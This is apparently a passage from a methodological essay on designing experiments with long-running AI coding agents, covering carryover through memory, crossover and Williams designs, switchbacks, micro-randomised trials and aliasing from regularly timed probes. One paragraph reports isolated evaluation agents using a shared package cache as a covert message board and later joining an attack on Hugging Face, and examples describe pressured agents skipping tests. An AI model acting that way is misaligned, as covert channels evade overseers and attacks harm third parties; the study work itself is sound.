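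The direction of carryover matters as much as its size. If pressure makes the agent test less afterwards and calm makes it test more, the true effect is worse than −15, so the conclusion that pressure does harm still holds. Carryover could overturn that conclusion only if pressure made the agent test much more afterwards, for example because an untested merge caused an accident and the agent wrote itself a strict new rule.

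In eight papers with significant results that Liu and Zhang reviewed, the estimated carryover difference averaged 0.35 times the treatment effect. It would have had to be 1.17 times the effect to overturn the result. These figures come mostly from survey respondents who answered two questions, and they can't be used to estimate carryover in agents that reread their own notes for days.

### The case for whole-run conditions

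The standard defence against carryover in medical research is a washout, a gap between treatments that lets the first one's effect fade. Senn concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that an adequate washout is the only defence, but leaving an agent idle may remove none of the carryover. Crossovers are also unsuitable for treatments with permanent effects, such as the vaccines that Li and colleagues mention, and a condition that leads an agent to save a script can have a similarly lasting effect.

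If each run stays under one condition, much of this carryover becomes part of the effect of ten days of pressure, one of the three estimands introduced at the start. When the effect grows during a run, comparing separate runs measures its average over both halves. A crossover measures that average minus half the carryover difference. Growth and carryover tend to occur together, because notes that make the effect grow will still be there after the switch.

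The crossover's precision also depends on r, which may be lower for agents than for patients. Patients arrive with lasting differences in age, genes and severity of illness, whereas runs of the same model on the same repository start out identical and can differ only through chance events and their consequences. If r = 0, a crossover is no more precise than separate runs of the same total length, and the only remaining difference is that the crossover is subject to carryover.

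If runs differ because they have different repositories, researchers can remove that variation without switching conditions. They start two runs with the same repository and the same schedule of requests, and hurry only one of them. Suppose that everything the two blocks of a run have in common comes from the repository and the requests. The run term uᵢ is then the same for both members of a pair and cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. What remains of each run's ten-day average is noise with variance s²(1−r)/2, so with n/2 pairs the estimate has variance

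2 × [s²(1−r)/2]/(n/2) = 2s²(1−r)/n

This is the same as for the crossover. With the figures above, 20 runs in ten pairs give a standard error of 2 points and no carryover bias. A doctor cannot pair patients this way, because a patient has no exact copy to receive the other treatment.

Pairing works less well if runs diverge along the way, for instance because one agent happens to write a careless note on day two. Branching both conditions from one saved state would also make the history up to the fork identical. But these differences last because the agent's persistent state preserves them, and the same state could preserve the effect of pressure. A high correlation between blocks of otherwise identical runs is therefore a reason to suspect carryover, even though it also gives the crossover its advantage.

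The crossover remains attractive when researchers cannot reproduce a run's circumstances. A company might have six agents working for six different teams, whose live colleagues make it impossible to create a matching copy of any run. Comparing three of the agents with the other three would mostly measure differences between the teams. A crossover is probably the better choice if the condition has little lasting effect and the company wants to know what happens when it changes the condition for agents already at work.

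### Keeping separate runs separate

Separate runs lose much of their advantage if they share a memory store. A hurried agent might save the note "small changes: full tests optional", and a calm agent might later read it. In the earlier invented figures for unprobed runs, hurrying lowered testing by 19 points, from 81% to 62%. If shared notes changed these figures to 75% and 66%, the researchers would measure a drop of only 9 points.

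Agents can use each other's entries without knowing that others are there. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store that the instructions presented as its own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of the numbers needed for a joint answer. When all four shared one store, both of these agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 in another researcher's independent version, but they never did with private stores.

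A small change in the instructions can determine whether agents read each other's entries. In a study by Abrahamsson and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 trials when they had a standing instruction to check their workspace again before submitting an answer, and in 1 of 50 when the researchers removed it. A pilot study that finds no contamination is therefore weak evidence that a later study with different wording will have none.

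Information can pass between agents through channels that don't look like memory. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI evaluations that were meant to be isolated used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Even harmless entries in shared memory can change results. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one user give a GPT-4o agent a convention that suited only that user, such as counting "last year" as the past 12 months. The agent then served other users using the same memory store. Across three sets of tasks, such conventions changed 57 to 71% of the later results. They chose conventions likely to cause trouble and tasks related to them, so these rates do not apply to shared memory in general.

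Cleaning the entries before storing them reduced contamination from 57% to 6% where the agents shared a conversation, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases, where they also shared program code. For an experiment, removing the shared store is safer than cleaning it.

Researchers could instead freeze the memory store. *AgenticSTS* (2026), a testbed for long-running agents, compares five configurations with saved memories fixed and new writes disabled. Freezing the store works for measuring how existing memories help, but it would remove one of the main ways pressure could have a lasting effect on the repository agent.

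It would be better to give each run in the repository study its own writable store. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* suggests separating stores by experimental condition and logging which version of the agent wrote each entry that another reads. Separating stores by condition stops hurried agents from influencing calm ones, but ten hurried runs sharing a store would still influence each other. If one of them wrote a bad rule on day two, all ten might follow it, and an analysis that treated them as independent would greatly overstate its precision. The log should therefore record which run wrote each entry, and researchers should check it for reads across runs before comparing the conditions.

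## In what order should conditions come, and how long should each last?

When researchers switch conditions inside a run, the order of the conditions determines which blocks an earlier condition affects, and the length of each block determines how much data remains once that effect has faded.

### Balancing the order

Suppose the researchers compare four kinds of message in the repository study: calm requests (A), requests that mention a deadline (B), requests from a waiting customer (C) and requests from an impatient manager (D). Each run has four blocks of two and a half days, one per condition. If every run used the order ABCD, the manager's requests would always come last, when the tests are slowest.

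Counterbalancing means varying the order of conditions across runs so that such influences affect all conditions equally. Using all 24 possible orders of four conditions would take at least 24 runs. A Latin square needs only four. It is a table with runs as rows and blocks as columns, in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column.

| | Cyclic square | Williams square |
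|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| Run 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| Run 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| Run 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

Each row of the cyclic square shifts the row above by one place, so every condition appears once in each position. But C comes immediately after B in three of the four runs and comes first in the other. If deadline messages (B) lower testing by 10 points in the next block, the average for C (waiting customers) falls by 7.5 points and the other averages don't change. The researchers would then wrongly attribute the drop to waiting customers.

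In the Williams square, each of the twelve possible ordered pairs of neighbours occurs once: AB, BD and DC in the first row; BC, CA and AD in the second; CD, DB and BA in the third; and DA, AC and CB in the fourth. The same 10-point carryover now lowers A, C and D by 2.5 points each.

Williams published the method in 1949. The statistical software company SAS gives the first row for six conditions as 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4, and the equivalent for four is 1, 2, 4, 3, or ABDC. Each later row adds one to every number in the row above, and the highest number returns to 1. This works because the steps between neighbours all differ, whereas in the cyclic square every step is one. If you count forwards and return to 1 after 4, 1 to 2 is one step, 2 to 4 is two, and 4 to 3 is three. Adding one to every number keeps these steps the same, so across the four rows each condition is followed exactly once by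 each of the others.

An odd number of conditions requires two squares, according to Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*. For three conditions, the two squares contain all six possible orders. Researchers should then randomly assign the sequences to runs. *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials*, by Wang, Wang and Gong, presents a single program that builds the square and randomizes the assignment.

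Balance alone does not make the plain averages comparable. B never follows itself in a Williams square, so its carryover lowers the other three averages but not its own, and B looks 2.5 points better against them than it should. Researchers can correct this by adding a term for the preceding condition to the analysis, or they can use a strongly balanced design, in which each condition also follows itself. Penn State gives one for two conditions. With H for hurried and C for calm, its four runs are HCCH, CHHC, HHCC and CCHH. Each condition then has eight blocks, of which three follow a hurried block, three follow a calm block and two open a run. If hurrying takes 10 points from whatever comes next, both averages fall by 3.75 points and the difference between them stays the same.

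When both conditions follow similar histories, that difference is the direct effect of the current condition, not the effect of hurrying for the whole run.

### What a balanced order assumes

These designs assume that carryover affects only the next block and that its size doesn't depend on the condition in that block. Penn State defends the first assumption, arguing that if carryover from the preceding block is negligible, older carryover usually is too, and that designs for longer carryover are too cumbersome to be practical. This is reasonable for a drug that leaves the body, but an agent's notes can last for the rest of the run.

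Suppose a deadline block (condition B) leads the agent to write the note "small changes: full tests optional", and every later block in that run then loses 10 points. B comes before each of the other conditions in two of the four runs of the Williams square, so A, C and D each lose 5 points on average. B loses nothing, which makes deadlines look 5 points less harmful than they are. Adding a term for the preceding condition, alongside terms for run and period, only reduces this bias to between 3.8 and 4.3 points, depending on which condition the researchers compare with B. The plain averages for A, C and D are still comparable with one another, since the note affects them equally often.

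The note may also affect a hurried agent more than a calm one. If it takes 20 points from a hurried block and 5 from a calm one, carryover no longer cancels in the strongly balanced design. The hurried average falls by 7.5 points and the calm average by 1.9, so the researchers overstate the direct harm of hurrying by 5.6 points.

A balanced order takes no extra run time, so there is little reason not to use one. But it only spreads carryover across conditions. To reduce carryover, researchers have to change what happens between blocks or how long the blocks last.

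### Washout, clearing and burn-in

Researchers running drug trials usually wait between treatments. An international guideline, ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), recommends a washout period, for example at least five elimination half-lives. After five half-lives, about 3% of the drug remains. If a drug's half-life makes the wait impractical, researchers may give the treatments to separate groups instead.

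Leaving an agent idle may not reduce carryover at all, so researchers would have to measure the half-life of carryover in merges instead of hours. In the earlier invented example of geometric decay, five half-lives would take about 68 merges of calm work, or almost three and a half days at 20 merges a day. A ten-day run has room for very few gaps of that length.

Researchers can instead **clear the state** by deleting the history and notes between blocks and restoring the repository. This removes the carryover, but it also changes the agent being studied. An agent cleared on the evening of day five starts day six with none of the knowledge it had gathered, and Froger and colleagues found that agents without a past read more files and write more than agents with one. The result therefore describes an agent with a short memory, which may be the right result if the owner also clears the agent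 daily. Researchers who clear the state should do so at every boundary, even where the condition stays the same, because otherwise the measured effect of switching conditions will include the effect of the reset.

Deleting only the notes from the previous block is less drastic, but it leaves scripts and merged code behind. Someone also has to decide which notes came from the pressure.

A **burn-in** leaves the agent alone and discards the first part of each block from the analysis. The agent already works under the new condition during this time, so examples of the new behaviour can replace the old ones. In 1938, before the method had this name, Brandt compared diets by switching the same dairy cows between them and discarded the milk yields recorded just after each switch. ICH permits something similar when patients take repeated doses. The new treatment may start while the old drug is still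 leaving the body, provided that it continues long enough before the measurements for the old drug to clear and the new one to reach a steady level.

**Lengthening the blocks** also dilutes carryover, because the affected merges become a smaller share of each block, but it leaves fewer blocks to compare. Statisticians have worked out this trade-off in detail for switchback designs.

### Switchbacks when the carryover length is known

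A switchback experiment repeatedly switches one whole system between conditions, usually at random. Ride-hailing companies switch an entire city at once because a new pricing rule for half of its drivers would also affect the other half. The city is then a single experimental unit, like an agent run, and earlier conditions can affect its later behavior.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, derived the best schedule for a switchback experiment when carryover lasts a known number of periods, m. They assume that the outcome in a period depends only on the conditions in that period and the m periods before it, not on later ones. Later conditions shouldn't affect an agent unless it can see the schedule, for example in a calendar file.

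Their estimator uses a period only if it and the preceding m periods were all under the same condition. It weights each usable outcome Yₜ by the inverse of the probability that the schedule would make it usable:

estimate = 1/(T − m) × Σ [Yₜ × 1(all hurried)/P(all hurried) − Yₜ × 1(all calm)/P(all calm)]

T is the number of periods, the sum runs from period m + 1 to T, and 1(…) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If the assumptions hold, the estimate is right on average over all the schedules that random assignment could have produced.

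Switching too often leaves few periods with a uniform recent past. Switching too rarely leaves few independent draws. Bojinov and colleagues looked for the schedule with the smallest expected squared error in the worst case, across all outcomes within a fixed range. The best schedule flips a fair coin at periods

1, 2m + 1, 3m + 1, …, (n − 2)m + 1

where n = T/m is a whole number of at least four. With 12 periods and m = 2, the coin flips come at periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. Blocks in the middle last m periods, and the first and last are twice as long. Dividing time more finely makes no difference. If carryover lasts two hours, the coin flips are two hours apart whether a period is an hour or half an hour.

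For a ten-day run with one day of carryover, the researchers would flip a coin on days 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Suppose that this gives HHCCHCCCHH, and that the agent tests 60% of merges on every hurried day and 80% on every calm day. The usable days are 2 and 10 for hurried, each with a weight of two, and 4, 7 and 8 for calm, each with a weight of four. The estimate is

(2 × 60 + 2 × 60 − 4 × 80 × 3)/9 = −80 points

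although the true effect is −20. The estimator is unbiased, but the variance formula from Bojinov and colleagues gives a standard error of 88 points in this example, because the weights for the two conditions rarely balance. Subtracting a constant chosen in advance, such as 70%, from every outcome solves most of the problem. The expected value stays the same, the estimate for this schedule becomes −17.8, and the standard error falls to about 6 points. Anyone who applies the formula to a single agent run should make this adjustment or use ordinary averages of the usable days.

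The exact schedule matters less than choosing roughly the right block length. In simulations with 120 periods and m = 2, the worst-case squared error was 26.8 for the best schedule, 27.9 for equal blocks of three periods and 33.7 for a new coin flip every period.

Misjudging m mattered more. When the true m was 2 and the total effect was 3, designing for m = 3 still gave the right estimate on average but raised the variance from 8.0 to 11.9. Designing for m = 1 cut the variance to 4.0 but gave an average estimate of 2. Bojinov and colleagues therefore advise choosing a value slightly too high over one that is much too low. In this simulation, though, the m = 1 design was closer to the truth on average, because its lower variance outweighed its bias. A longer experiment would reduce the variance but not the bias.

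They also propose a way to find m. Researchers run one experiment designed for a short carryover, p₁, and another designed for a longer one, p₂, on two comparable units or on two stretches of time far enough apart. If carryover lasts no longer than p₁, both experiments estimate the same effect, so a significant difference between the estimates is evidence that carryover lasts longer than p₁. Researchers can repeat the test with other values until they find a length that fits. For agents, the comparable units could be two groups of runs with the same starting state.

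This test can be as weak as the carryover test for the two-period crossover. The average estimates from the simulated designs for one and two periods of carryover differ by 1, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 3.5. A test at the 5% level would detect that m is more than 1 only about 6% of the time. Subtracting a constant first would raise this figure, but a non-significant result would still be poor evidence that carryover is short.

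If a note lasts for the rest of the run, there is no m to find, and the test may not reveal this. If the agent writes the note on the first day of both experiments, almost every measurement in both is made with the note in place, so the two estimates may agree.

### When carryover fades but never quite ends

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, do not require carryover to stop after a fixed time. They assume instead that the system gradually forgets its past, which they call mixing. Imagine two copies of an agent with different pasts that get the same condition and the same requests from now on. Each copy has a probability distribution over the states it could be in, and the assumption is that the two distributions approach each other by at least a fixed proportion every period:

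distance after a period ≤ e^(−1/t_mix) × distance before it

After k periods, at most e^(−k/t_mix) of the original distance between the two distributions remains, where t_mix is the mixing time. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. This bound holds however the surroundings change, as long as both copies experience the same changes.

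A permanent note violates this assumption. If one copy has the note and the other doesn't, the probability that the note exists is one for the first copy and zero for the second on every later day, so the distance stays at one and no finite mixing time exists. Deleting notes occasionally may not help enough. If each day has a 10% chance of removing the difference, the mixing time is about 9.5 days, almost the length of the run. Hu and Wager state that their assumption excludes systems in which early actions have lasting or accumulating effects.

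For systems that do mix, they analysed switchbacks with equal blocks of length l and a coin flip for each block. The simplest estimate is the difference between the average outcomes under the two conditions. Carryover affects the beginning of each block, so its contribution to the average is proportional to 1/l. The number of blocks is T/l, so the variance is proportional to l/T. For some constants a and c,

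mean squared error ≈ a/l² + c × l/T

This is smallest when l grows in proportion to T^(1/3). The typical error then shrinks as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) without carryover, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, rather than four times as much.

A burn-in of b periods multiplies the carryover bias by e^(−b/t_mix). If b is (t_mix/2) × log T, this factor is T^(−1/2). Blocks need to be only slightly longer than the burn-in, so there are about T/log T of them. The error therefore shrinks as √(log T/T), nearly as fast as it would without carryover.

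That rate holds only if the effect of the condition is about the same during the burn-in as after it. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out hours when the effect is different. If the difference is large, this simple estimator does best in the long run with no burn-in and long blocks.

Hu and Wager's corrected estimator avoids the problem. When fair coin flips set the conditions, about half of the blocks repeat the previous block's condition, so their opening hours do not follow a switch. The estimator discards the opening hours that do follow a switch and gives about double weight to the others to replace them. It achieves the faster rate for the whole run, including the burn-in hours, as long as the system mixes.

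These rates apply as an experiment becomes very long. In a ten-day experiment, the constants matter more. Hu and Wager suggest that a burn-in of half a block may be reasonable in practice, and they recommend testing candidate lengths in experiments and partly simulated data.

Extra runs reduce the variance but leave the carryover bias unchanged, so the number of runs matters too. In an invented example, the agent makes 20 merges a day and half of the blocks in each run are hurried. A calm block that follows a hurried one has the geometric shortfall described earlier. Chance differences between blocks have a standard deviation of 10 points, whatever the block length. There is no burn-in, and the bias includes only carryover from the preceding block.

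| Block length | Bias | Typical error, 1 run | Typical error, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| One day | 6.4 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Two and a half days | 3.7 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Five days | 2.0 | 14.3 | 3.7 |

With a single run, one-day blocks do best of the four. With 20 runs, five-day blocks do best, and their error is just over half that of one-day blocks.

### When frequent switching pays

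Chance differences in the agent's behaviour often last longer than a block. If the agent spends two days on a difficult part of the code, its testing may be unusual on both days, whichever condition is running. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. It is a reason to use short blocks, so that both conditions fall within the same difficult stretch.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model without carryover to show why frequent switching can make an estimate more precise. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the chance errors in successive periods of a day. If one condition lasts all day, the error of the estimate depends on the variance of e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …. If the condition alternates every period, it depends on the variance of e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − …, in which shared errors largely cancel. For two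 errors that each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 3.2 for the sum and 0.8 for the difference.

They then added carryover and compared designs for several more advanced estimators. With weak carryover and positively correlated errors, frequent switching was best. With uncorrelated errors, the designs were equivalent in large samples, though day-long blocks did better in small ones. With mostly negative correlations or strong carryover, day-long blocks were best. Simulations based on two 40-day datasets from a ride-hailing company showed the same pattern. Frequent switching did better when the new policy raised drivers' income by 0 to 2%, and day-long blocks did better when it raised income by 15%, which came with large carryover.

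Wen and colleagues suggest first judging how strong the carryover is. If it is strong, they suggest using day-long blocks. If it is weak, they suggest checking the correlation between errors and switching every period only if that correlation is positive.

The advice has to be adapted for agents, because Wen and colleagues treat separate days as independent. That is plausible for a city where few people order rides between one and five in the morning, but an agent with a lasting memory carries its notes from one day to the next. For such an agent, the equivalent of an independent day is a whole run, so strong carryover is an argument for using one condition per run.

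*Bias-Variance Tradeoffs for Designing Simultaneous Temporal Experiments*, by Xiong, Chin and Taylor, found the same tension between correlated errors and carryover, and also compared fixed with random block lengths. Random lengths generally gave less carryover bias but more variance, because some blocks were long by chance. Random lengths also let researchers check whether the effect differs in long blocks, which would suggest that carryover lasts longer than they assumed.

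In their simulations, the best time to switch depended on the aim. Switching just after a quiet period reduced carryover bias, because few events just before the switch could influence later ones. Switching at the busiest time reduced variance, because both conditions then had many similar events near the switch. For an agent, a quiet night before the switch may remove little of the carryover.

With several runs, the schedules can balance one another. In *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) tested changes to items in an online shop. They treated a fixed fraction of the items at every step, and treated each item equally often over the experiment. This gave more precise estimates than randomising items and times independently. For the repository agent, researchers could draw a random schedule of five hurried and five calm days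 for one run, and give a second run the opposite schedule. Every day then has one run in each condition, and each run spends equal time in both. The design assumes that one run's condition doesn't affect another's outcome, so the runs must not share memory.

### Drawing a condition for every request

A micro-randomised trial draws a condition afresh at every decision point, a moment when the treatment could be delivered, so it has no blocks in the usual sense. Health researchers use such trials to study phone messages. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial for people who are trying to stop smoking. Four times a day, the phone prompts them to report their urge to smoke. If they aren't driving, the system then sends a coping tip with a probability of one half. The outcome is whether the person smokes in the next three hours. The analysis pools all the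 moments when people weren't driving, and can also compare the tip's effect at low and high urges.

*Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day trial with 373 adults. Each day, the system randomly chose one of six types of supportive text message or no message, and one of three time windows. Participants rated their mood from 1 to 9 three hours later. On average, no type raised mood by more than 0.06 points, and none of the effects was significant. Two types appeared to help when sent in the morning to people in poor or fair health, but the researchers examined many combinations, so this finding needs confirmation.

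Mood rose during the first two weeks and then levelled off. In the larger trial these participants came from, symptoms of depression fell by 25% over the 60 days, with no significant difference between the groups that got tips and the group that got none. Anyone comparing symptoms before and after the tips could easily have attributed that improvement to them. Random draws throughout the 60 days separate a message's effect from such a trend.

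For the repository agent, each new request could be a decision point. The harness flips a coin to add either a hurrying sentence or a neutral one of equal length, then records whether the agent runs the full tests before the resulting merge. If requests overlap, the harness should flip the coin only when the agent is free to start the next one, just as the smoking trial skips people who are driving. At 20 requests a day, a ten-day run has 200 coin flips.

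The trial estimates the short-term, or proximal, effect of one message:

effect = average over decision points of E[Y | past, hurried] − E[Y | past, calm]

Y is one if the agent tests the merge and zero otherwise, and the past is everything the trial has produced so far. Carryover does not bias this estimate, because the coin flip for the current request is independent of all earlier flips. But it does change the pasts that the estimate averages over. By day six, about half of the agent's requests have come with a hurrying message, so the result may not describe an agent that has never received one.

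The estimate also leaves out harm that affects hurried and calm requests equally. Suppose the agent tests 88% of calm requests and 85% of hurried ones on day one. Earlier hurried messages then lead it to write a careless note, and from day three the figures are 70% and 67%. The estimated effect is −3 points throughout, which misses the 18-point fall that the messages caused in both figures. This design therefore cannot show the effect of hurrying the agent for a whole run.

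The immediate effect defined at the start covers the six hours after a request. About four more requests would arrive in that time, each with its own coin flip. Researchers can avoid this overlap by spacing the decision points six hours apart, which leaves 40 draws in ten days. If they keep drawing for every request, the six-hour result describes one message followed by a random mixture of others.

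### Ten one-day blocks

Suppose researchers choose one-day blocks and a six-hour burn-in for the hurried (H) and calm (C) conditions. One run follows HHCHCCHCCH, and a second follows the opposite, CCHCHHCHHC. The agent makes 20 merges a day at an even pace, so each burn-in removes five merges.

Each run lasts 240 hours. The ten burn-ins take up 60 of these, leaving 180 hours and 150 merges, or 75 merges per condition. Day one has no block before it, but the researchers discard its first six hours too, so that every day contributes the same hours. Other burn-in rules would keep different amounts of data from the first run.

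| Rule | Hours kept | Hurried merges | Calm merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 240 | 100 | 100 |
| Discard six hours from every block | 180 | 75 | 75 |
| Discard six hours only after a switch | 204 | 85 | 85 |
| Keep only days that follow a day under the same condition | 72 | 20 | 40 |

Discarding hours only after a switch keeps more data, but the early hours then come only from day one and days that repeat the previous day's condition, so they need extra weight, as in Hu and Wager's corrected estimator. The last rule allows for a full day of carryover and keeps only days 2, 6 and 9, less than a third of the run.

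Block length also determines how much of the run a six-hour burn-in uses up.

| Block length | Blocks in ten days | Hours kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20 | 120 | 50% |
| One day | 10 | 180 | 75% |
| Two days | 5 | 210 | 88% |
| Five days | 2 | 228 | 95% |

Keeping 75% of the data is worthwhile only if six hours removes most of the carryover. The three invented patterns from earlier give these average shortfalls, in percentage points, for a calm block that follows a hurried one.

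| Merges kept | Geometric decay | Step at compaction | Permanent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 on the first day | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13 |
| Last 15 (six-hour burn-in) | 11.1 | 10.4 | 13 |
| Last 5 (18-hour burn-in) | 8.4 | 4 | 13 |
| All 20 on the second day (24-hour burn-in) | 4.6 | 4 | 13 |

Six hours is too short in every case. Across the two runs, six of the ten calm days follow a hurried day, so under geometric decay the calm average would be almost 7 points too low, and the researchers would underestimate the harm from hurrying by at least that much. Two-day blocks with a one-day burn-in would remove much more of the carryover, but they would leave only five blocks per run and discard half of the data.

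If the carryover ends at a compaction, the researchers could end the burn-in at the first compaction after each switch instead of at a fixed hour. In this example, that would keep nine merges a day with a shortfall of 4 points. But hurried agents may fill their context windows sooner, which would make the burn-in shorter in one condition than in the other. A safer rule is to give both conditions the longest wait for a compaction observed in pilot runs. With fixed daily blocks, the burn-in also discards the same hours every day, which matters if the agent's work follows a daily cycle.

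If pilot runs show a permanent shift, the researchers should keep each run under one condition or fork it before the pressure starts.

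## How can regular timing hide or invent a pattern?

If each block lasts one day, starts at midnight and has a six-hour burn-in, the researchers never analyse merges made between midnight and 6 a.m. If the repository agent tests a larger share of its merges at night, when nobody is waiting for them, the researchers will underestimate its testing on every day of the run and can't detect the error from their data. Regularly timed probes are more prone to this error because they observe the agent only at single moments.

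### The Nyquist limit

Sampling means measuring something at separate moments. Samples can reveal a cycle only if they are frequent enough to catch its rises and falls, which takes more than two per cycle. With exactly two, both could be taken as the cycle crosses its average, and the samples would show no variation.

Regular samples can reveal only cycles longer than twice the interval between samples. Probes every six hours, for example, can reveal only cycles longer than 12 hours. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), a guide to finding cycles in astronomical data, explains this limit, called the Nyquist limit, in detail.

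A faster cycle still affects the samples, but it looks like a slower one:

apparent frequency = |f − k × f_s|

In this formula, f is the true frequency, f_s is the sampling rate, and k is the whole number closest to f/f_s. The formula maps every frequency into the range between zero and half the sampling rate. The fast cycle produces exactly the same samples as a slow cycle at the apparent frequency, so the two can't be told apart from the samples alone. Irregular probe times break this exact match, but *Nonparametric spectral density estimation from irregularly sampled data* (Geoga and Beckman, 2025) shows that ordinary methods of estimating cycles can still suffer from aliasing.

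### A daily cycle probed every 24 or 23 hours

In an invented example, the agent's chance of testing a merge follows the same smooth cycle every day, between 90% at 3 a.m. and 70% at 3 p.m., with an average of 80%. Researchers give the agent a planted task every 24 hours and average the results over many runs that all start at the same hour.

The cycle and the probes both have a frequency of one per day, so k is 1, the apparent frequency is zero, and the cycle shows up as a constant error. A team that probes at 3 p.m. finds a testing rate of 70% every day, while a team that probes at 3 a.m. finds 90%. Both teams conclude that the agent is perfectly stable, and their estimates of how often it tests are each off by 10 points.

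Now suppose the probes come every 23 hours. Each probe comes an hour earlier in the day than the last, so the daily cycle appears to last 552 hours, or 23 days. Its apparent frequency is |1/24 − 1/23| = 1/552 per hour.

| Probe | Hours into the run | First probe at 3 p.m. | First probe at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% (3 p.m.) | 90% (3 a.m.) |
| 3 | 46 | 71% (1 p.m.) | 89% (1 a.m.) |
| 5 | 92 | 75% (11 a.m.) | 85% (11 p.m.) |
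| 7 | 138 | 80% (9 a.m.) | 80% (9 p.m.) |
| 9 | 184 | 85% (7 a.m.) | 75% (7 p.m.) |
| 11 | 230 | 89% (5 a.m.) | 71% (5 p.m.) |

A ten-day run covers less than half of the apparent cycle, so each team would see only a steady rise or fall. One team would report that the agent becomes more careful during a long run, and the other that it becomes less careful. Repeating the runs at the same starting hours would make both teams more confident in their results.

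Fixed hours are common in practice. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests most of its language models daily on about 100 short tasks, starting at 2 a.m. Eastern time. A fixed hour suits its aim of detecting changes from one day to the next, because a daily cycle affects both days equally. But the average scores describe the models at about 2 a.m. and could be wrong for the afternoon. It tests a few models only once a week, so a weekly cycle would also add a constant error to their scores.

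### Hours, steps and tokens

A long agent run has several rhythms that probes could fall in step with, and they don't all run on the same clock.

Server load varies with the time of day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed requests sent through one Chinese service to openly released models in late 2025. Requests were fewest between 6 and 8 a.m. and most frequent between 3 and 4 p.m., with stronger peaks on weekdays than at weekends. Load can affect an agent's speed without affecting its results. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one GPT-4.1 agent setup over five days and found that replies were faster at the weekend but scores were fairly stable.

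The people who work with the agent also keep daily and weekly schedules. The repository agent gets most of its requests and answers during office hours, and a question it asks at 8 p.m. may wait until morning. This is probably its strongest daily rhythm. A ten-day run covers the weekly rhythm unevenly, with two weekend days if it starts on a Monday and four if it starts on a Saturday.

Scheduled wake-ups can change the timing of probes. An agent that wakes every four hours can answer an inline probe only when it wakes, so its answers are always a multiple of four hours apart, whatever times the researchers chose. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* describes a proof by Eyer and Bartholdi that a Nyquist limit still applies to unevenly spaced samples if all the gaps are multiples of a fixed interval. With a four-hour interval, the probes can't identify cycles shorter than eight hours,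 even if the researchers choose at random which wake-ups to probe.

Other cycles depend on how much the agent does. A harness might repeat the agent's task list every 50 steps, or compact its history after a set number of tokens. Suppose the harness compacts the repository agent's history after every 150,000 new tokens. At 25,000 tokens an hour, compaction happens every six hours. If busy servers slow the agent to 20,000 tokens an hour by day and it runs at 30,000 by night, compaction happens every seven and a half hours by day and every five by night. Probes every six hours would then fall at different points in the compaction cycle.

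Scheduling probes by steps could make this worse. If a step adds about 750 tokens, the harness compacts the history every 200 steps. Probes run every 100 steps would then always occur when the context window is either newly compacted or half full, and never when it is nearly full. Researchers should therefore record the time of day, the step number and the number of tokens since the last compaction for every probe, so they can see which parts of each cycle their probes missed.

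### Does a model's performance depend on the time of day?

Some users suspect hosted models give worse answers when servers are busy. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, tested whether performance varies in a regular pattern over time. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months in 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. The question listed four statements about connecting two batteries to two bulbs. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly accepted or rejected, and its average score was 0.632 out of 1.

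Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores at each time, then used Fourier analysis, which divides the variation in a series among cycles of different frequencies. Six frequencies passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculated that these cycles made up about 20% of the variance in the averages. A curve combining all six had a range of 0.139 points.

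If those figures are right, the time of a test could easily decide which of two similar models appears better. But chance could account for much of the result. For each frequency, Tschisgale and Wulff set the significance threshold at the level that only 5% of 1,000 shuffled copies of the series exceeded. Their method examines 88 frequencies, so about four should pass by chance even if performance never changes. The six they found are not many more, especially as the two longest periods are neighbours that form one broad peak. A stricter test would compare each observed peak with the highest peak at any frequency in each shuffled series.

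The overall variation also suggests that the cycles account for less than 20% of the variance. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so if performance never changed, averages of ten independent scores would have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The observed value was 0.083. Cycles that made up 20% of the variance would have raised it to about 0.092. The 20% figure is probably too high partly because it comes from the strongest six of 88 frequencies. Even in pure noise, six frequencies contain about 7% of the variance on average, and the strongest six contain more.

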